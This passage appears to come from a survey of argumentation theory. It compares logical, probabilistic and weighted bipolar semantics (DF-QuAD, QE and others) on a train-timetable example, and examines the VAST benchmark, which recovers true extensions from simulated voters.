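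The true formulas may not correspond to any extension. Suppose the timetable is out of date but the train leaves at 9:10 anyway. Then p and r are both false, and q is true because its "if" part is false. Each of the three subsets contains a falsehood. Each also implies that at least two of the formulas are true, so every extension contains an argument for that false conclusion. The true formulas form an extension only if they can refute every false formula in the base. This is the condition of full rebuttal again, and here q alone refutes neither p nor r. A base that contains only a single false statement is consistent, and every semantics accepts the statement.

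With other definitions of attack, a graph drawn from the logic of a dispute can yield accepted arguments that are not even consistent. Vesic shows that this happens with every definition that makes all attacks mutual, such as one where two arguments conflict only when their conclusions contradict each other. Suppose any two of p, q and r can be true together, but all three cannot. Three arguments that each restate one of these claims do not attack each other. When all attacks are mutual, any conflict-free set defends itself, so some stable extension contains all three arguments even though their conclusions cannot all be true.

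Cayrol's theorem also requires the graph to contain every argument that the base allows, which no actual debate does. Vesic gives an example with two arguments. Applied to the train, they are "The timetable is current, so the train leaves at 9:10" and "The timetable is not current". The second attacks the first and nothing attacks the second, so only the second is accepted. But the base also allows the argument "The timetable is current", which would attack the second. Because the graph omits that argument, the match with maximal consistent subsets fails.

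Amgoud and Besnard (2013) use such results to sharply criticise stable and grounded semantics in *Logical limits of abstract argumentation frameworks*. They consider all logics in which new premises never cancel an old conclusion, and only definitions of attack that meet some basic standards, such as consistent results. Stable semantics then either favours some maximal consistent subsets over others arbitrarily, or returns just the largest conflict-free sets of arguments, so the idea of defence makes no difference to the result. Grounded semantics, when it isn't arbitrary, keeps only what follows from the formulas that are involved in no contradiction, which excludes p, q and r in the train example. Vesic answers that the graph is still useful for explaining why a conclusion was accepted, which is fair, but the explanation does not make the conclusion more likely to be true. The criticism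 does not automatically carry over to everyday arguments with exceptions, such as the one about old lifts, because new information can cancel their conclusions.

Knowing which beliefs are more reliable removes some of the choice. Vesic describes an extension of Cayrol's theorem to ranked knowledge bases. Each subset keeps as many of the most reliable formulas as possible before the next rank is considered. If q and r rank above p, only {q, r} remains. Whether that is the true subset depends on whether the ranking is right.

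### Probabilities on arguments

A ranking is one way to bring in information that the arrows do not carry, and probabilities are another. Hunter and Thimm (2014), in *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, give each argument A a probability P(A), meaning the degree to which somebody believes that its premises and the step to its conclusion are both sound. That person believes A if P(A) is above 0.5 and disbelieves it if P(A) is below 0.5. Hunter and Thimm discuss several constraints, of which three matter most here:

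- *Coherence*: if A attacks B, then P(A) ≤ 1 − P(B).
- *Foundation*: if nothing attacks A, then P(A) = 1.
- *Optimism*: P(A) is at least 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of A's attackers.

These are the two conditions on T in another form. If two arguments cannot both be true, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, which is the coherence condition. If every false argument has a true attacker, the probability that an argument A is false cannot exceed the sum of its attackers' probabilities, which is the optimism condition. When A has no attackers, that sum is zero and P(A) must be 1, so optimism includes foundation. Anyone who finds full rebuttal implausible in a debate therefore has a reason to doubt both optimism and foundation.

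The standard semantics are special cases. If P can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, Hunter and Thimm's fuller definition yields exactly the complete extensions. It adds to coherence and foundation that an argument has probability 1 if all its attackers have probability 0, and has probability 0 only if some attacker has probability 1. Hunter and Thimm claim that coherence and foundation are enough without these additions, but this isn't quite right. On the chain C → B → A, we can give C probability 1 and the others 0 without violating either, although {C} is not complete because C defends A. Reinstatement, the addition that rules out this example, caused the error about the lift. Coherence alone would let us disbelieve both the claim that the lift can carry less than 500 kg and the claim that it can carry 1,000 kg.

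Thimm's *A Probabilistic Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2012) had already linked the semantics to entropy, a measure of how uncommitted a set of probabilities is. The grounded extension corresponds to the highest-entropy assignment that satisfies coherence and optimism. Stable extensions, if they exist, correspond to the lowest-entropy assignments that do. This explains why grounded semantics so often leaves arguments undecided, but a less committed assignment is not necessarily more accurate.

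Thimm justified full belief in an unattacked argument only "if no further information is available". Hunter and Thimm argue for dropping foundation on the grounds that further information often is available. Somebody watching a televised debate may know enough to doubt an argument but have no way of replying to it, so the doubt never appears in the graph. Similarly, a passenger who was on the platform all morning might give the remark about the clerk a probability of 0.2. Coherence then allows a probability of up to 0.8 for B, the claim that the timetable is out of date. If the passenger gives B 0.8, the 9:10 claim can have at most 0.2. The passenger now believes only B, which is true, although nobody has mentioned the cleaner. Probabilities can also favour one argument in the circle of witnesses. Somebody who knows Ana can give her argument 0.9 and the other two 0.1 each, which satisfies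 coherence. Optimism would rule this out, because coherence and optimism together force all three to 0.5.

The drawback is that the graph no longer requires anyone to accept any argument. Coherence only sets upper limits, so a reasoner can assign 0 to every argument and still satisfy it. Hunter and Thimm also consider a compromise in which an unattacked argument must have a probability of at least 0.5. A reasoner then can't disbelieve unattacked arguments, but can still give every argument exactly 0.5 and believe none of them. Another of their options, which keeps optimism only for arguments that have attackers, does force some conclusions. On the platform, P(C) = 0.2 would then fix P(B) at 0.8 and P(A) at 0.2. But this option assumes that people have raised every relevant objection to the claims they attacked, while allowing that they missed objections to the claims they did not attack.

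Later work lets beliefs depart further from the graph. *Belief in attacks in epistemic probabilistic argumentation* (Polberg, Hunter and Thimm, 2017) applies degrees of belief to the attacks as well, so a reader could doubt whether the new frame attacks the old timetable. *Probabilistic Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Hunter and Thimm) presents a method that fills in missing probabilities from the ones a person supplies, and it still works when the supplied values contradict the graph. All these methods depend on the accuracy of the supplied probabilities. If a passenger wrongly gives the clerk's visit a probability of 0.9, coherence requires them to give the true claim that the timetable is out of date a probability of at most 0.1.

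## How weighted and bipolar semantics score a claim, and when they disagree

Coherence and similar constraints on probabilities often allow more than one value for a claim. Weighted semantics also start from supplied numbers, but on a graph without cycles they assign exactly one strength to each argument. Two weighted semantics can still lead to opposite verdicts on the same graph with the same starting numbers.

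Suppose passengers are discussing the claim that the train leaves at 9:10. Two arguments support it: the departure board shows that time, and a conductor has just confirmed it. Four passengers each object that this train usually leaves later. A language model gives the claim a base score of 0.5, each supporting argument 0.9 and each objection 0.5. Nothing attacks or supports these six arguments, so their strengths equal their base scores.

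### Two formulas

Potyka (2019), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation*, describes two steps that DF-QuAD and QE share. Each rule first combines the strengths of a claim's attackers and supporters into a single number, then uses that number to move the claim's strength up or down from its base score. Let b be the claim's base score, s₁, …, sₘ the strengths of its supporters, a₁, …, aₙ the strengths of its attackers, and σ the strength of the claim.

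Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced DF-QuAD as a replacement for an earlier rule whose results could jump abruptly. It works as follows:

- Combined support: S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ), or 0 if there are no supporters.
- Combined attack: A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ), or 0 if there are no attackers.
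- Strength: σ = b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S > A, and σ = b − b(A − S) otherwise.

S and A both lie between 0 and 1. The claim's score moves from its base score b toward either 1 or 0, and the difference between S and A is the fraction of that distance it moves. The full distance is 1 − b going up and b going down.

QE adds the strengths instead of multiplying:

- Net support: E = (s₁ + … + sₘ) − (a₁ + … + aₙ).
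- Share of the distance moved: h = E²/(1 + E²), which is always below 1.
- Strength: σ = b + (1 − b)h if E > 0, and σ = b − bh otherwise.

For the train, DF-QuAD gives S = 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and A = 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, so σ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0525 ≈ 0.526. QE gives E = 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2 and h = 0.04/1.04 ≈ 0.038, so σ ≈ 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.038 ≈ 0.481. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) follows a common convention of accepting a claim if its strength is at least 0.5. By that convention, DF-QuAD accepts the 9:10 departure and QE rejects it.

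The table shows what happens as the objections arrive one at a time, and continues up to seven.

| Objections | A | DF-QuAD strength | E | QE strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.995 | 1.8 | 0.882 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.745 | 1.3 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.620 | 0.8 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.558 | 0.3 | 0.541 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.526 | −0.2 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.511 | −0.7 | 0.336 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.503 | −1.2 | 0.205 |
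| 7 | 0.992 | 0.499 | −1.7 | 0.129 |

At seven objections, DF-QuAD rejects the claim too. Under both rules, then, enough middling arguments beat two strong ones.

The switching points follow from how each rule weights a score. Both rules put a claim above its base score exactly when its supporters outweigh its attackers. In QE, an argument with strength v has weight v. In DF-QuAD, the combined support S exceeds the combined attack A when the product of (1 − s) over the supporters is smaller than the product of (1 − a) over the attackers. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so an argument with strength v has weight −ln(1 − v).

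| Strength of the argument | Weight in QE | Weight in DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

In QE, two supporters at 0.9 have a combined weight of 1.8, so they outweigh three objections at 0.5 but not four. In DF-QuAD, their combined weight is 4.61, so they outweigh six such objections but not seven.

The rules also differ in how far objections can lower the claim's strength. In DF-QuAD, A cannot exceed 1 and S stays at 0.99, so no number of objections can push the strength below 0.495. In QE, the strength falls towards 0 as objections are added. This difference matters for systems like Freedman and colleagues', which label a claim uncertain if its strength lies between two thresholds. With thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55, DF-QuAD would return "uncertain" for four or more objections, while QE would return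 "false" for five or more.

### What an arguer gains by adding arguments

Suppose someone who wants the claim rejected can add as many objections as they like. If each objection scores only 0.1, they would need 19 under QE and 44 under DF-QuAD. Few people would write 44 weak objections, but a language model can do it in seconds. The objections can all make the same point, because neither formula takes an argument's content into account. Seven rewordings of one passenger's remark therefore have the same effect as remarks from seven passengers.

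QE gives more weight to the number of arguments than DF-QuAD does. If an arguer splits an objection that scores 0.75 into two that score 0.5 each, the combined attack stays at 0.75 in DF-QuAD but rises to 1 in QE.

DF-QuAD instead favours a near-perfect score for a single argument. Raising an objection from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles its weight in DF-QuAD and hardly changes it in QE. Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that one argument of strength 1 brings the total for its side to 1, so any others on that side make no difference, an effect called *saturation*. If an objection has strength 1, the claim's strength is b × S, which can never exceed its base score. If a supporter also has strength 1, the claim returns to its base score, and adding arguments to either side cannot change it.

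Similarly, in any long debate with reasonable arguments on both sides, DF-QuAD returns roughly the base score it started with, because S and A both approach 1 and their difference approaches 0. If that base score is a language model's initial rating of the claim, as in one version of Han and colleagues' system, the debate has almost no influence on the verdict. For example, with a base score of 0.7 and seven objections, the train claim ends at 0.698 under DF-QuAD and 0.180 under QE.

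Some systems limit these incentives. Freedman and colleagues allow any number of arguments on each side but propose a training penalty for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument. The penalty makes scores more consistent but doesn't prevent double counting, because two paraphrases that each score 0.6 still have a combined strength of 0.84 in DF-QuAD. Han and colleagues fix the number of arguments instead. In their simplest version, each speaker in a debate transcript contributes one argument for or against the claim, so nobody gains by writing more. The verdict then depends partly on how many speakers each side has.

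A rule could also count only the strongest argument on each side. Potyka discusses several such rules, and *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation* (Wang and Shen, 2026) formalises the idea behind them. Under such a rule, repeating an argument doesn't change the score, so the 9:10 departure survives any number of objections at 0.5. But independent confirmation doesn't change the score either, so a claim with one witness at 0.8 scores the same as a claim with ten such witnesses.

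### Which design principles bear on truth

Researchers usually compare weighted semantics by listing properties that a sensible rule should have. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, collected 29 such properties from the literature and showed that versions of two principles imply them all. *Balance* requires any difference between a claim's strength and its base score to reflect an imbalance between its attackers and supporters. *Monotonicity* requires, roughly, that extra or stronger attackers never raise a claim's strength, and that extra or stronger supporters or a higher base score never lower it.

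Monotonicity is the source of the incentive to add weak arguments. If an extra attacker can never help the claim, somebody arguing against it never loses by adding one. Even if the opponent refutes the new argument completely, it just has a strength of 0 and no effect. A rule that averaged the objections would penalise weak ones, but it would violate monotonicity and give no credit for confirmation. Monotonicity also isn't always right as a principle of evidence. If a well-prepared advocate can find only feeble objections to a claim, that is some reason to believe it.

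The principle also applies only to arguments that directly support or attack the claim. In larger graphs, an argument can help the claim along one path and harm it along another. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives a QE example in which removing either of two arguments raises the claim's strength, but removing both lowers it, so it is hard to say whether either argument helped.

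*Open-mindedness* requires that enough evidence can move a strength as close as we like to 0 or 1. This matters for truth-tracking because a rule without it cannot correct a badly wrong base score. The *Euler-based semantics* from *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018) lacks this property. It uses the same net support E as QE, but with the formula σ = 1 − (1 − b²)/(1 + b × eᴱ), where e ≈ 2.718, so no attack can lower the strength below b². Potyka considers a claim with a base score of 0.9 and attackers that also score 0.9. One attacker lowers the claim to about 0.86 and ten lower it to 0.81, where it stays. Under QE, one attacker lowers it to about 0.50 and ten to about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the Euler-based semantics can never reject a claim whose base score is above 0.71, because 0.71² is more than 0.5.

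Potyka counts DF-QuAD as open-minded, but *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) does not. Potyka's definition requires only that the strength approach 0 or 1 as the combined evidence approaches its limit, and DF-QuAD meets that requirement. But the train claim cannot fall below 0.495 once it has its two supporters, so in practice DF-QuAD can keep a claim's strength from approaching 0. Open-mindedness also has a drawback, because a rule that lets good evidence overturn any base score lets a large number of bad arguments do so too.

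Another principle, Potyka's *duality*, requires attack and support to have symmetrical effects. Suppose we score a claim with base score b, then score its negation with base score 1 − b and the attackers and supporters swapped. Under DF-QuAD and QE, the two strengths add up to 1, as probabilities would, but under the Euler-based semantics they may not. In one of Potyka's examples, a single argument with strength 0.8 raises a base score of 0.5 to 0.65 when it supports a claim, but lowers it only to 0.39 when it attacks. The strengths of the claim and its negation then add up to more than 1, so the result depends slightly on which one we score.

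Wang and Shen distinguish three ways of weighing quality against quantity. *Quality precedence* ranks claims by their strongest arguments, *cardinality precedence* ranks them by the number of arguments with nonzero strength, and *compensation* lets several weak arguments balance a strong one. They prove that no rule can combine compensation with either of the others. DF-QuAD and QE both allow compensation, though at different rates. Cardinality precedence is the least suitable for debates in which arguers can write freely, because a long list of arguments at 0.01 would outweigh a short list at 0.9. The choice between quality precedence and compensation depends on whether the weaker arguments are independent pieces of evidence, a condition that none of these principles includes.

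### The rectified-linear semantics

In May 2026, Alfano and colleagues proposed new rules to repair what they consider anomalies in the existing ones. Three of their examples involve arguments with a strength of 1:

- *One certain attacker.* If a claim with a base score of 1 has a single attacker of strength 1, DF-QuAD gives the claim 0, and would do so for any base score. The Euler-based semantics leaves it at 1. Alfano and colleagues favour 0.5, which is also QE's answer.
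- *Two certain attackers and one certain supporter.* DF-QuAD leaves the claim at its base score, as if the second attacker did not exist.
- *Nearly equal sides.* If two attackers of strength 1 face no supporters, QE lowers a base score of 1 to 0.2. It gives the same result if twelve attackers face ten supporters, because E is −2 in both cases.

Their main repair is to replace E with δ = E × |E|/T, which measures net support relative to the amount of argument. T is either the total strength of all attackers and supporters or the total for the stronger side. One new rule, a modified QE, uses δ in the old formula. The other, the *rectified-linear semantics*, uses the simpler formula σ = b + γδ/2, cut off at 0 and 1. The constant γ sets how much the other arguments count relative to the base score, and is normally 1. With twelve attackers and ten supporters, the rectified-linear semantics gives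 0.91 or 0.83, depending on the choice of T. Both new rules satisfy all twelve principles that Alfano and colleagues consider.

Because δ always has the same sign as E, both new rules put a claim on the same side of its base score as QE does, so they do not settle the disagreement about the train. With T as the total for both sides, the rectified-linear semantics gives the claim a strength of 0.495 after four objections, so it rejects the claim by a smaller margin than QE does. After nine objections, the strength is 0.

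Some of the anomalies are probably not errors. If the twelve attackers and ten supporters are independent and equally good pieces of evidence, each supporter cancels one attacker, leaving two attackers, and QE correctly ignores the ten cancelled pairs. If the arguments on each side overlap heavily, a lead of twelve to ten means much less, and the repair is sensible. The claim and attacker that both have a score of 1 cannot both be certain if they contradict each other. Those inputs are already incoherent, so no formula can give a correct answer.

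Alfano and colleagues also use a debate about AI and jobs as an example of existing rules giving opposite results. They report strengths of 0.41, 0.19 and 0.37 under the Euler-based semantics, DF-QuAD and QE, and 0.62 under a rule modelled on neural networks. However, the formula they give for the last rule yields about 0.35, so the claim is rejected under all four rules. The train example is a better illustration of opposite results.

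### When the strengths do not settle

If a graph has no cycles, a program can calculate each strength once, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and working towards the claim. Systems that build a tree of arguments under a claim fall into this case. If the graph has cycles, the program has to start from the base scores and apply the formula repeatedly until the strengths stop changing, which may never happen.

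Potyka gives an example with two arguments, X and Y, whose base scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Each attacks itself and supports the other. Under DF-QuAD, the strength of X goes from 0.90 to 0.18, 0.96, 0.06, 0.99 and so on, with swings that approach the full range from 0 to 1. Somebody would accept X if they stopped after an even number of updates and reject it after an odd number. QE also oscillates on this graph.

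Scaling down the effect of attackers and supporters can stop the oscillation, but it makes the rule less open-minded. Dividing the effect by 1.9 makes DF-QuAD settle on this example, but then no evidence can move any claim more than about 53 percent of the way to 0 or 1. A better remedy is to move each strength only part of the way towards its new value at each step. With half-steps, X settles at about 0.64. As of 2019, nobody had found a graph on which sufficiently small steps failed, but nobody had proved that they always work. In 2026, Wang and Shen still describe the theory as largely unknown.

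The rectified-linear semantics can oscillate too. Alfano and colleagues prove that a smoothed version settles if every argument lies on at most one cycle, or if γ is small enough relative to the number of arrows pointing at any one argument. In their experiments, the new rules settled on at least 95 percent of the test graphs.

Wang and Shen guarantee convergence on every graph by giving each argument two numbers, one for acceptability and one for rejectability. An argument's supporters raise its acceptability, while its attackers raise its rejectability but never lower its acceptability. With four objections, the train claim gets an acceptability of 0.74 and a rejectability of 0.33 under their quality-based rule, and 0.87 and 0.82 under their rule based on numbers of arguments. Wang and Shen leave combining the two numbers into an overall strength to future work, so their rules do not yet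 determine whether to accept the claim.

Cycles are hard to avoid in some truth-discovery problems. In *An Empirical Study of Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks for Truth Discovery*, Potyka and Booth (2024) jointly score websites and the claims they make. A claim is more believable if trustworthy sites make it, and a site is more trustworthy if it makes believable claims, so sites and claims support each other in a cycle.

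### Strength and probability

DF-QuAD's strength is a probability in one special case, a tree of arguments that contains only attacks. Suppose each argument is present with a probability equal to its base score, independently of the others. Grounded semantics accepts an argument if it is present and none of its attackers is accepted. The branches of a tree share no arguments, so we can multiply their probabilities. A claim with base score b, whose attackers are accepted with probabilities a₁, …, aₙ, is therefore accepted with probability b(1 − a₁)…(1 − aₙ), which is DF-QuAD's formula for a claim without supporters. For graphs in general, Alfano and colleagues note that such a calculation may have to consider exponentially many possible graphs, whereas a weighted semantics usually needs much less computation.

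The probability reading needs stronger assumptions when a claim has supporters. One set of assumptions is that each score is the probability that an argument is sound, that one sound supporter would prove the claim, and that one sound attacker would disprove it. If the arguments are also sound or unsound independently of each other, then S is the probability that at least one supporter is sound, and A is the probability that at least one attacker is. For the train, S is 0.99 and A is 0.9375. But the claim cannot be both proved and disproved, so these probabilities cannot both be correct.

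We can treat this conflict like the one between Oslo and Rome, by starting with independent arguments and then ruling out the cases in which both sides have a sound one. Three possibilities remain:

1. Only the supporters include a sound argument, with a weight of 0.99 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.0619.
2. Only the attackers do, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.9375 ≈ 0.0094.
3. Neither side does, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.0006, and the claim keeps its base score of 0.5.

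The probability of the claim is therefore (0.0619 + 0.0003)/0.0719, or about 0.87, while DF-QuAD gives 0.526. When the base score is 0.5, the two calculations always agree on whether the claim is more likely true than false, because both depend on whether S is greater than A. So under these assumptions DF-QuAD is right about which is more likely, but the strength it assigns badly understates how confident we should be.

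Arguments are often better understood as evidence that makes a claim more or less likely without proving it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then multiplies the claim's odds by a factor for each independent piece of evidence. The rule modelled on neural networks, which *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2022) summarises, also multiplies the odds. Its multiplier is eᴱ, which is correct if each argument's strength is the logarithm of its factor. For the train, it gives 0.45. But under another natural reading, an argument's score of 0.5 means that the claim is as likely as not on that evidence alone. Objections scored 0.5 would then be no evidence, and any number of them should leave the claim's odds unchanged. Asking a language model to rate an argument from 0 to 1 does not determine which meaning the number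 has.

All these calculations require independent sources. *Higher-Order Quadripolar Argumentation Framework and Encoded Semantics* (2026) recommends product rules for attacks and supports from mutually independent sources. Duplicates violate this condition completely. Suppose the four passengers are all repeating what one porter told them, so their objections are either all sound or all unsound. The probability that at least one is sound is then 0.5 instead of 0.94. With A = 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.745, and three more passengers repeating the story would not change this. If the seven objections were counted separately, the claim would be rejected.

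If we know only the individual scores, the probability that at least one objection is sound can be anywhere from the highest score to the sum of the scores, capped at 1. The highest score is correct if the objections are either all sound or all unsound, and the capped sum is correct if no two can be sound at once. DF-QuAD's product lies between them and is correct if the objections are independent. QE does not cap its sum, which is 2 for the four passengers and so cannot be a probability.

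Dependence among supporters matters just as much. If the departure board and the conductor rely on the same data feed and are right or wrong together, S falls from 0.99 to 0.9. Four independent objections are then enough for DF-QuAD to reject the claim.

Merging duplicate arguments before scoring would solve the simplest cases, but when arguments only partly overlap, somebody has to estimate by how much. *Formulating Semantics of Probabilistic Argumentation by Characterizing Subgraphs* (2016) notes that assuming independence makes the calculation more efficient, and that models without this assumption may be unusable in many situations. Ten arguments can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and without independence each combination may need its own probability. Someone who gains by submitting more arguments also has a reason to reword duplicates so that nobody recognises them.

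## A test of truth recovery with simulated voters

Asking several people to vote on the arguments can provide information about truth that a graph's arrows lack. If their mistakes are mostly independent, the votes can single out the true extension even when each voter does only a little better than chance. Rossie and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called VAST (Voting and Argumentation Semantics for Truth-tracking). It generates random attack graphs, picks one extension of each as the truth and simulates voters of varying reliability.

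### Scoring a verdict in the criminal trial

We can label the four arguments in their criminal trial A (the fingerprints show that X is guilty), B (X has an alibi), C (the witness's report shows that Y is guilty) and D (the witness is unreliable because visibility was poor).

If the mutual attacks are between A and B, A and C, and C and D, the preferred extensions are {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. Suppose X did it, so {A, D} is the true extension. The jurors vote for or against each argument. A method then combines the votes with the graph and returns one or more extensions.

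VAST scores the result in two ways. *Exact recovery* is 1/k if the method returns k extensions and the true one is among them, and 0 otherwise. The *similarity metric* compares the result with the truth one argument at a time. An argument counts as accepted if every returned extension contains it, as rejected if none does, and as undecided otherwise. Each correct verdict adds 1, each wrong verdict subtracts 1, and undecided arguments add nothing.

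| Extensions returned | Exact recovery | Similarity (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|
| {A, D} | 1 | 4 |
| {A, D}, {B, D} | 0.5 | 2 |
| all three | 0.33 | 0 |
| {B, D} | 0 | 0 |
| {B, C} | 0 | −4 |

A method that wrongly clears both suspects by returning {B, D} gets the same similarity score as one that returns everything, but a lower score for exact recovery.

### How the benchmark works

Rossie and colleagues generated 726 graphs with 5 to 40 arguments, using three standard models of random networks. They kept only graphs with at least two preferred extensions, which excludes every graph without cycles. For each graph, they drew the true extension at random, once from the preferred extensions and once from the complete ones.

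A voter's *reliability* is the share of arguments on which the vote matches the true extension, so 50 percent is no better than tossing a coin. Each group has 100 votes with a fixed average reliability, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Voters cannot abstain, but they may accept arguments that attack each other. The 726 graphs, 11 reliability levels and two semantics give 15,972 test cases.

The simplest method is majority vote, which ignores the graph and accepts each argument that more voters accept than reject. Suppose five jurors vote as follows in the trial:

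| Argument | For | Against | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 3 |

If {A, D} is the truth, 14 of the 20 votes are right, a reliability of 70 percent. But the majority accepts A, B and D, although A and B attack each other. Majority judgments can be inconsistent even when each voter's judgments are consistent. In an example from Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), seven people judge two conditions and a conclusion that holds exactly when both conditions do. Three people accept everything, two accept only the first condition, and two accept only the second. Each condition then has a majority of five, but only three of the seven accept the conclusion.

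The other methods use the graph to avoid such results. Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation*, introduced the three that did best in the benchmark:

- *Utilitarian satisfaction* counts how many of each voter's judgements an extension matches, subtracts the number it contradicts, and picks the extension with the highest total over all voters. When nobody abstains, this is the extension whose members have the most net votes. In the example, {A, D} has 6, {B, D} has 4 and {B, C} has −2.
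- *Leximin satisfaction* uses the same count for each voter but picks the extension that is best for its least satisfied voter. It breaks ties by looking at the next least satisfied voter, and so on.
- *Attack removal* deletes an attack if the attacker has a smaller share of favourable votes than its target, then applies the semantics to what remains. Here it deletes the attacks from B on A, from C on A and from C on D, which leaves {A, D} as the only extension.

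VAST also includes approval methods, which measure only what share of each voter's accepted arguments an extension contains. Another method, labelling aggregation, starts by accepting only the arguments that at least one voter accepts and none rejects.

### Results under preferred and complete semantics

When the truth is a preferred extension, returning all the preferred extensions without using votes scores about 30 percent on exact recovery. Utilitarian satisfaction and attack removal are nearly perfect once voter reliability reaches 70 percent. Leximin satisfaction needs slightly more reliable voters, and the approval methods improve more slowly still. Labelling aggregation works only when reliability is 100 percent, because a single dissenting vote leaves an argument undecided at the method's first step. On the similarity metric, the methods rank in much the same order and score somewhat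 higher.

Most methods do much worse when the truth can be any complete extension. The trial graph, for example, has six complete extensions: {B}, {D}, the empty set and the three preferred extensions. Suppose that {B} is the truth and every juror correctly votes for B and against the other three arguments. The sets {B}, {B, C} and {B, D} all contain everything the jurors accept, so an approval method returns all three. Attack removal returns the same three sets, because C and D have equally little support and still attack each other. Both methods therefore score one third even with perfect voters. Utilitarian satisfaction returns only {B}, because it also counts the votes against C and D.

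The benchmark results fit this explanation. The two satisfaction methods still reach about 98 percent under complete semantics. The approval methods and attack removal fall from almost 100 percent to about 70 percent, even with perfectly reliable voters. On graphs where a few arguments have most of the attacks, these methods fall to about 40 percent.

Most methods give weak results until reliability passes 60 percent. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2016), in *Voting, Deliberation and Truth*, point to the Condorcet jury theorem as a justification for majority voting. Under the theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, but if each is more likely to be wrong, it becomes almost certain to be wrong. Adding up votes over whole extensions has the same weakness. Leximin satisfaction does better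 than the utilitarian version at 50 percent reliability and below, but works well only if the graph has few extensions.

### What the votes add and what the graph adds

To find out how much the graph helps, we need to know how well majority vote does without it. Rossie and colleagues give majority vote's exact recovery rate as 25 percent in one sentence and about 70 percent in another, though both seem to describe the same setting, with 100 votes, 60 percent reliability and preferred semantics.

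A rough calculation supports the higher figure. If 100 voters are each independently right about an argument with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.97 or 0.98, depending on how ties count. The majority recovers the true extension only if it is right about every argument, which has a probability of about 90 percent for 5 arguments and about 40 percent for 40. The average over the benchmark's graph sizes is roughly 70 percent. Utilitarian satisfaction scores above 95 percent in this setting, so its lead over majority vote is probably closer to 25 points than to 70.

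The lead is larger when there are few voters. With five votes at 60 percent reliability, majority vote scores 0. The paper again reports inconsistent figures, 50 or 60 percent for utilitarian satisfaction and 50 or 25 percent for attack removal, but even the lowest is well above majority vote.

The graph helps partly by pooling votes on different arguments. Under utilitarian satisfaction, the choice between {A, D} and {B, D} depends only on the votes on A and B, counted together, so a hundred jurors supply 200 relevant votes. If each vote has a 0.6 probability of being right, more than half of the 200 are right over 99 percent of the time. Under majority vote, the jurors have to get A and B right separately, as well as C and D. No preferred extension contains another, so any two differ on at least two arguments, and some pooling always occurs.

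The graph also reduces the number of candidates before anybody votes. Ten arguments can form 1,024 sets, and a graph may leave only three of them as preferred extensions. That is why returning every extension scores 30 percent, the same as picking one at random would score on average. The benchmark chooses the true extension at random, so the graph gives no reason to prefer it to the others, and any improvement over 30 percent has to come from the votes.

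### Conditions that favour the graph

In VAST, the true set of arguments is always an extension. The earlier conditions of compatibility and full rebuttal would guarantee this, but it may not hold in a real debate. In the museum example, B is the false argument that today is a public holiday, and it attacks A, the true argument that the museum is open. The only extension is {B}, so utilitarian satisfaction has to return {B} even if every voter knows that the holiday is tomorrow. Majority vote correctly returns {A} in that case. Attack removal deletes the attack on A but then accepts both arguments, including the one that everybody rejected. Rossie and colleagues' 2024 paper assumes that the graph contains all the relevant arguments and attacks, and that somebody has already removed the invalid ones. Much of the work of finding the truth would have to happen at that stage.

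The simulated voters also make the test easier because their mistakes are unrelated. For a given reliability, the program picks a vote at random from all those with the required number of errors, so voters are equally likely to misjudge any argument. In a real trial, one piece of bad evidence can mislead many jurors at once. Suppose all 100 jurors judge the witness correctly, but 55 believe a forged alibi and therefore misjudge both A and B. Average reliability is 72.5 percent, a level at which the best methods are nearly perfect in the benchmark. But {B, D} has 110 net votes and {A, D} has 90, so utilitarian satisfaction clears both suspects. Majority vote and attack removal make the same mistake. A language model that votes repeatedly could easily cause this problem, since its votes may all share one misconception. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a single model cast all eight votes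 on each solution.

All the data are synthetic. Rossie and colleagues say no real dataset with a known true extension exists, although they designed VAST to accept one. They tested only preferred and complete semantics, not grounded, stable or weighted ones.

When the truth is a preferred extension, grounded semantics would score 0 for exact recovery on every graph in VAST, even though every argument it accepts belongs to the true extension. VAST keeps only graphs with at least two preferred extensions. The grounded extension lies inside every preferred extension, so it could be preferred only if there were no others. Scoring false acceptances and missed truths separately would be fairer to grounded semantics.

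### Other simulations with voters and sources

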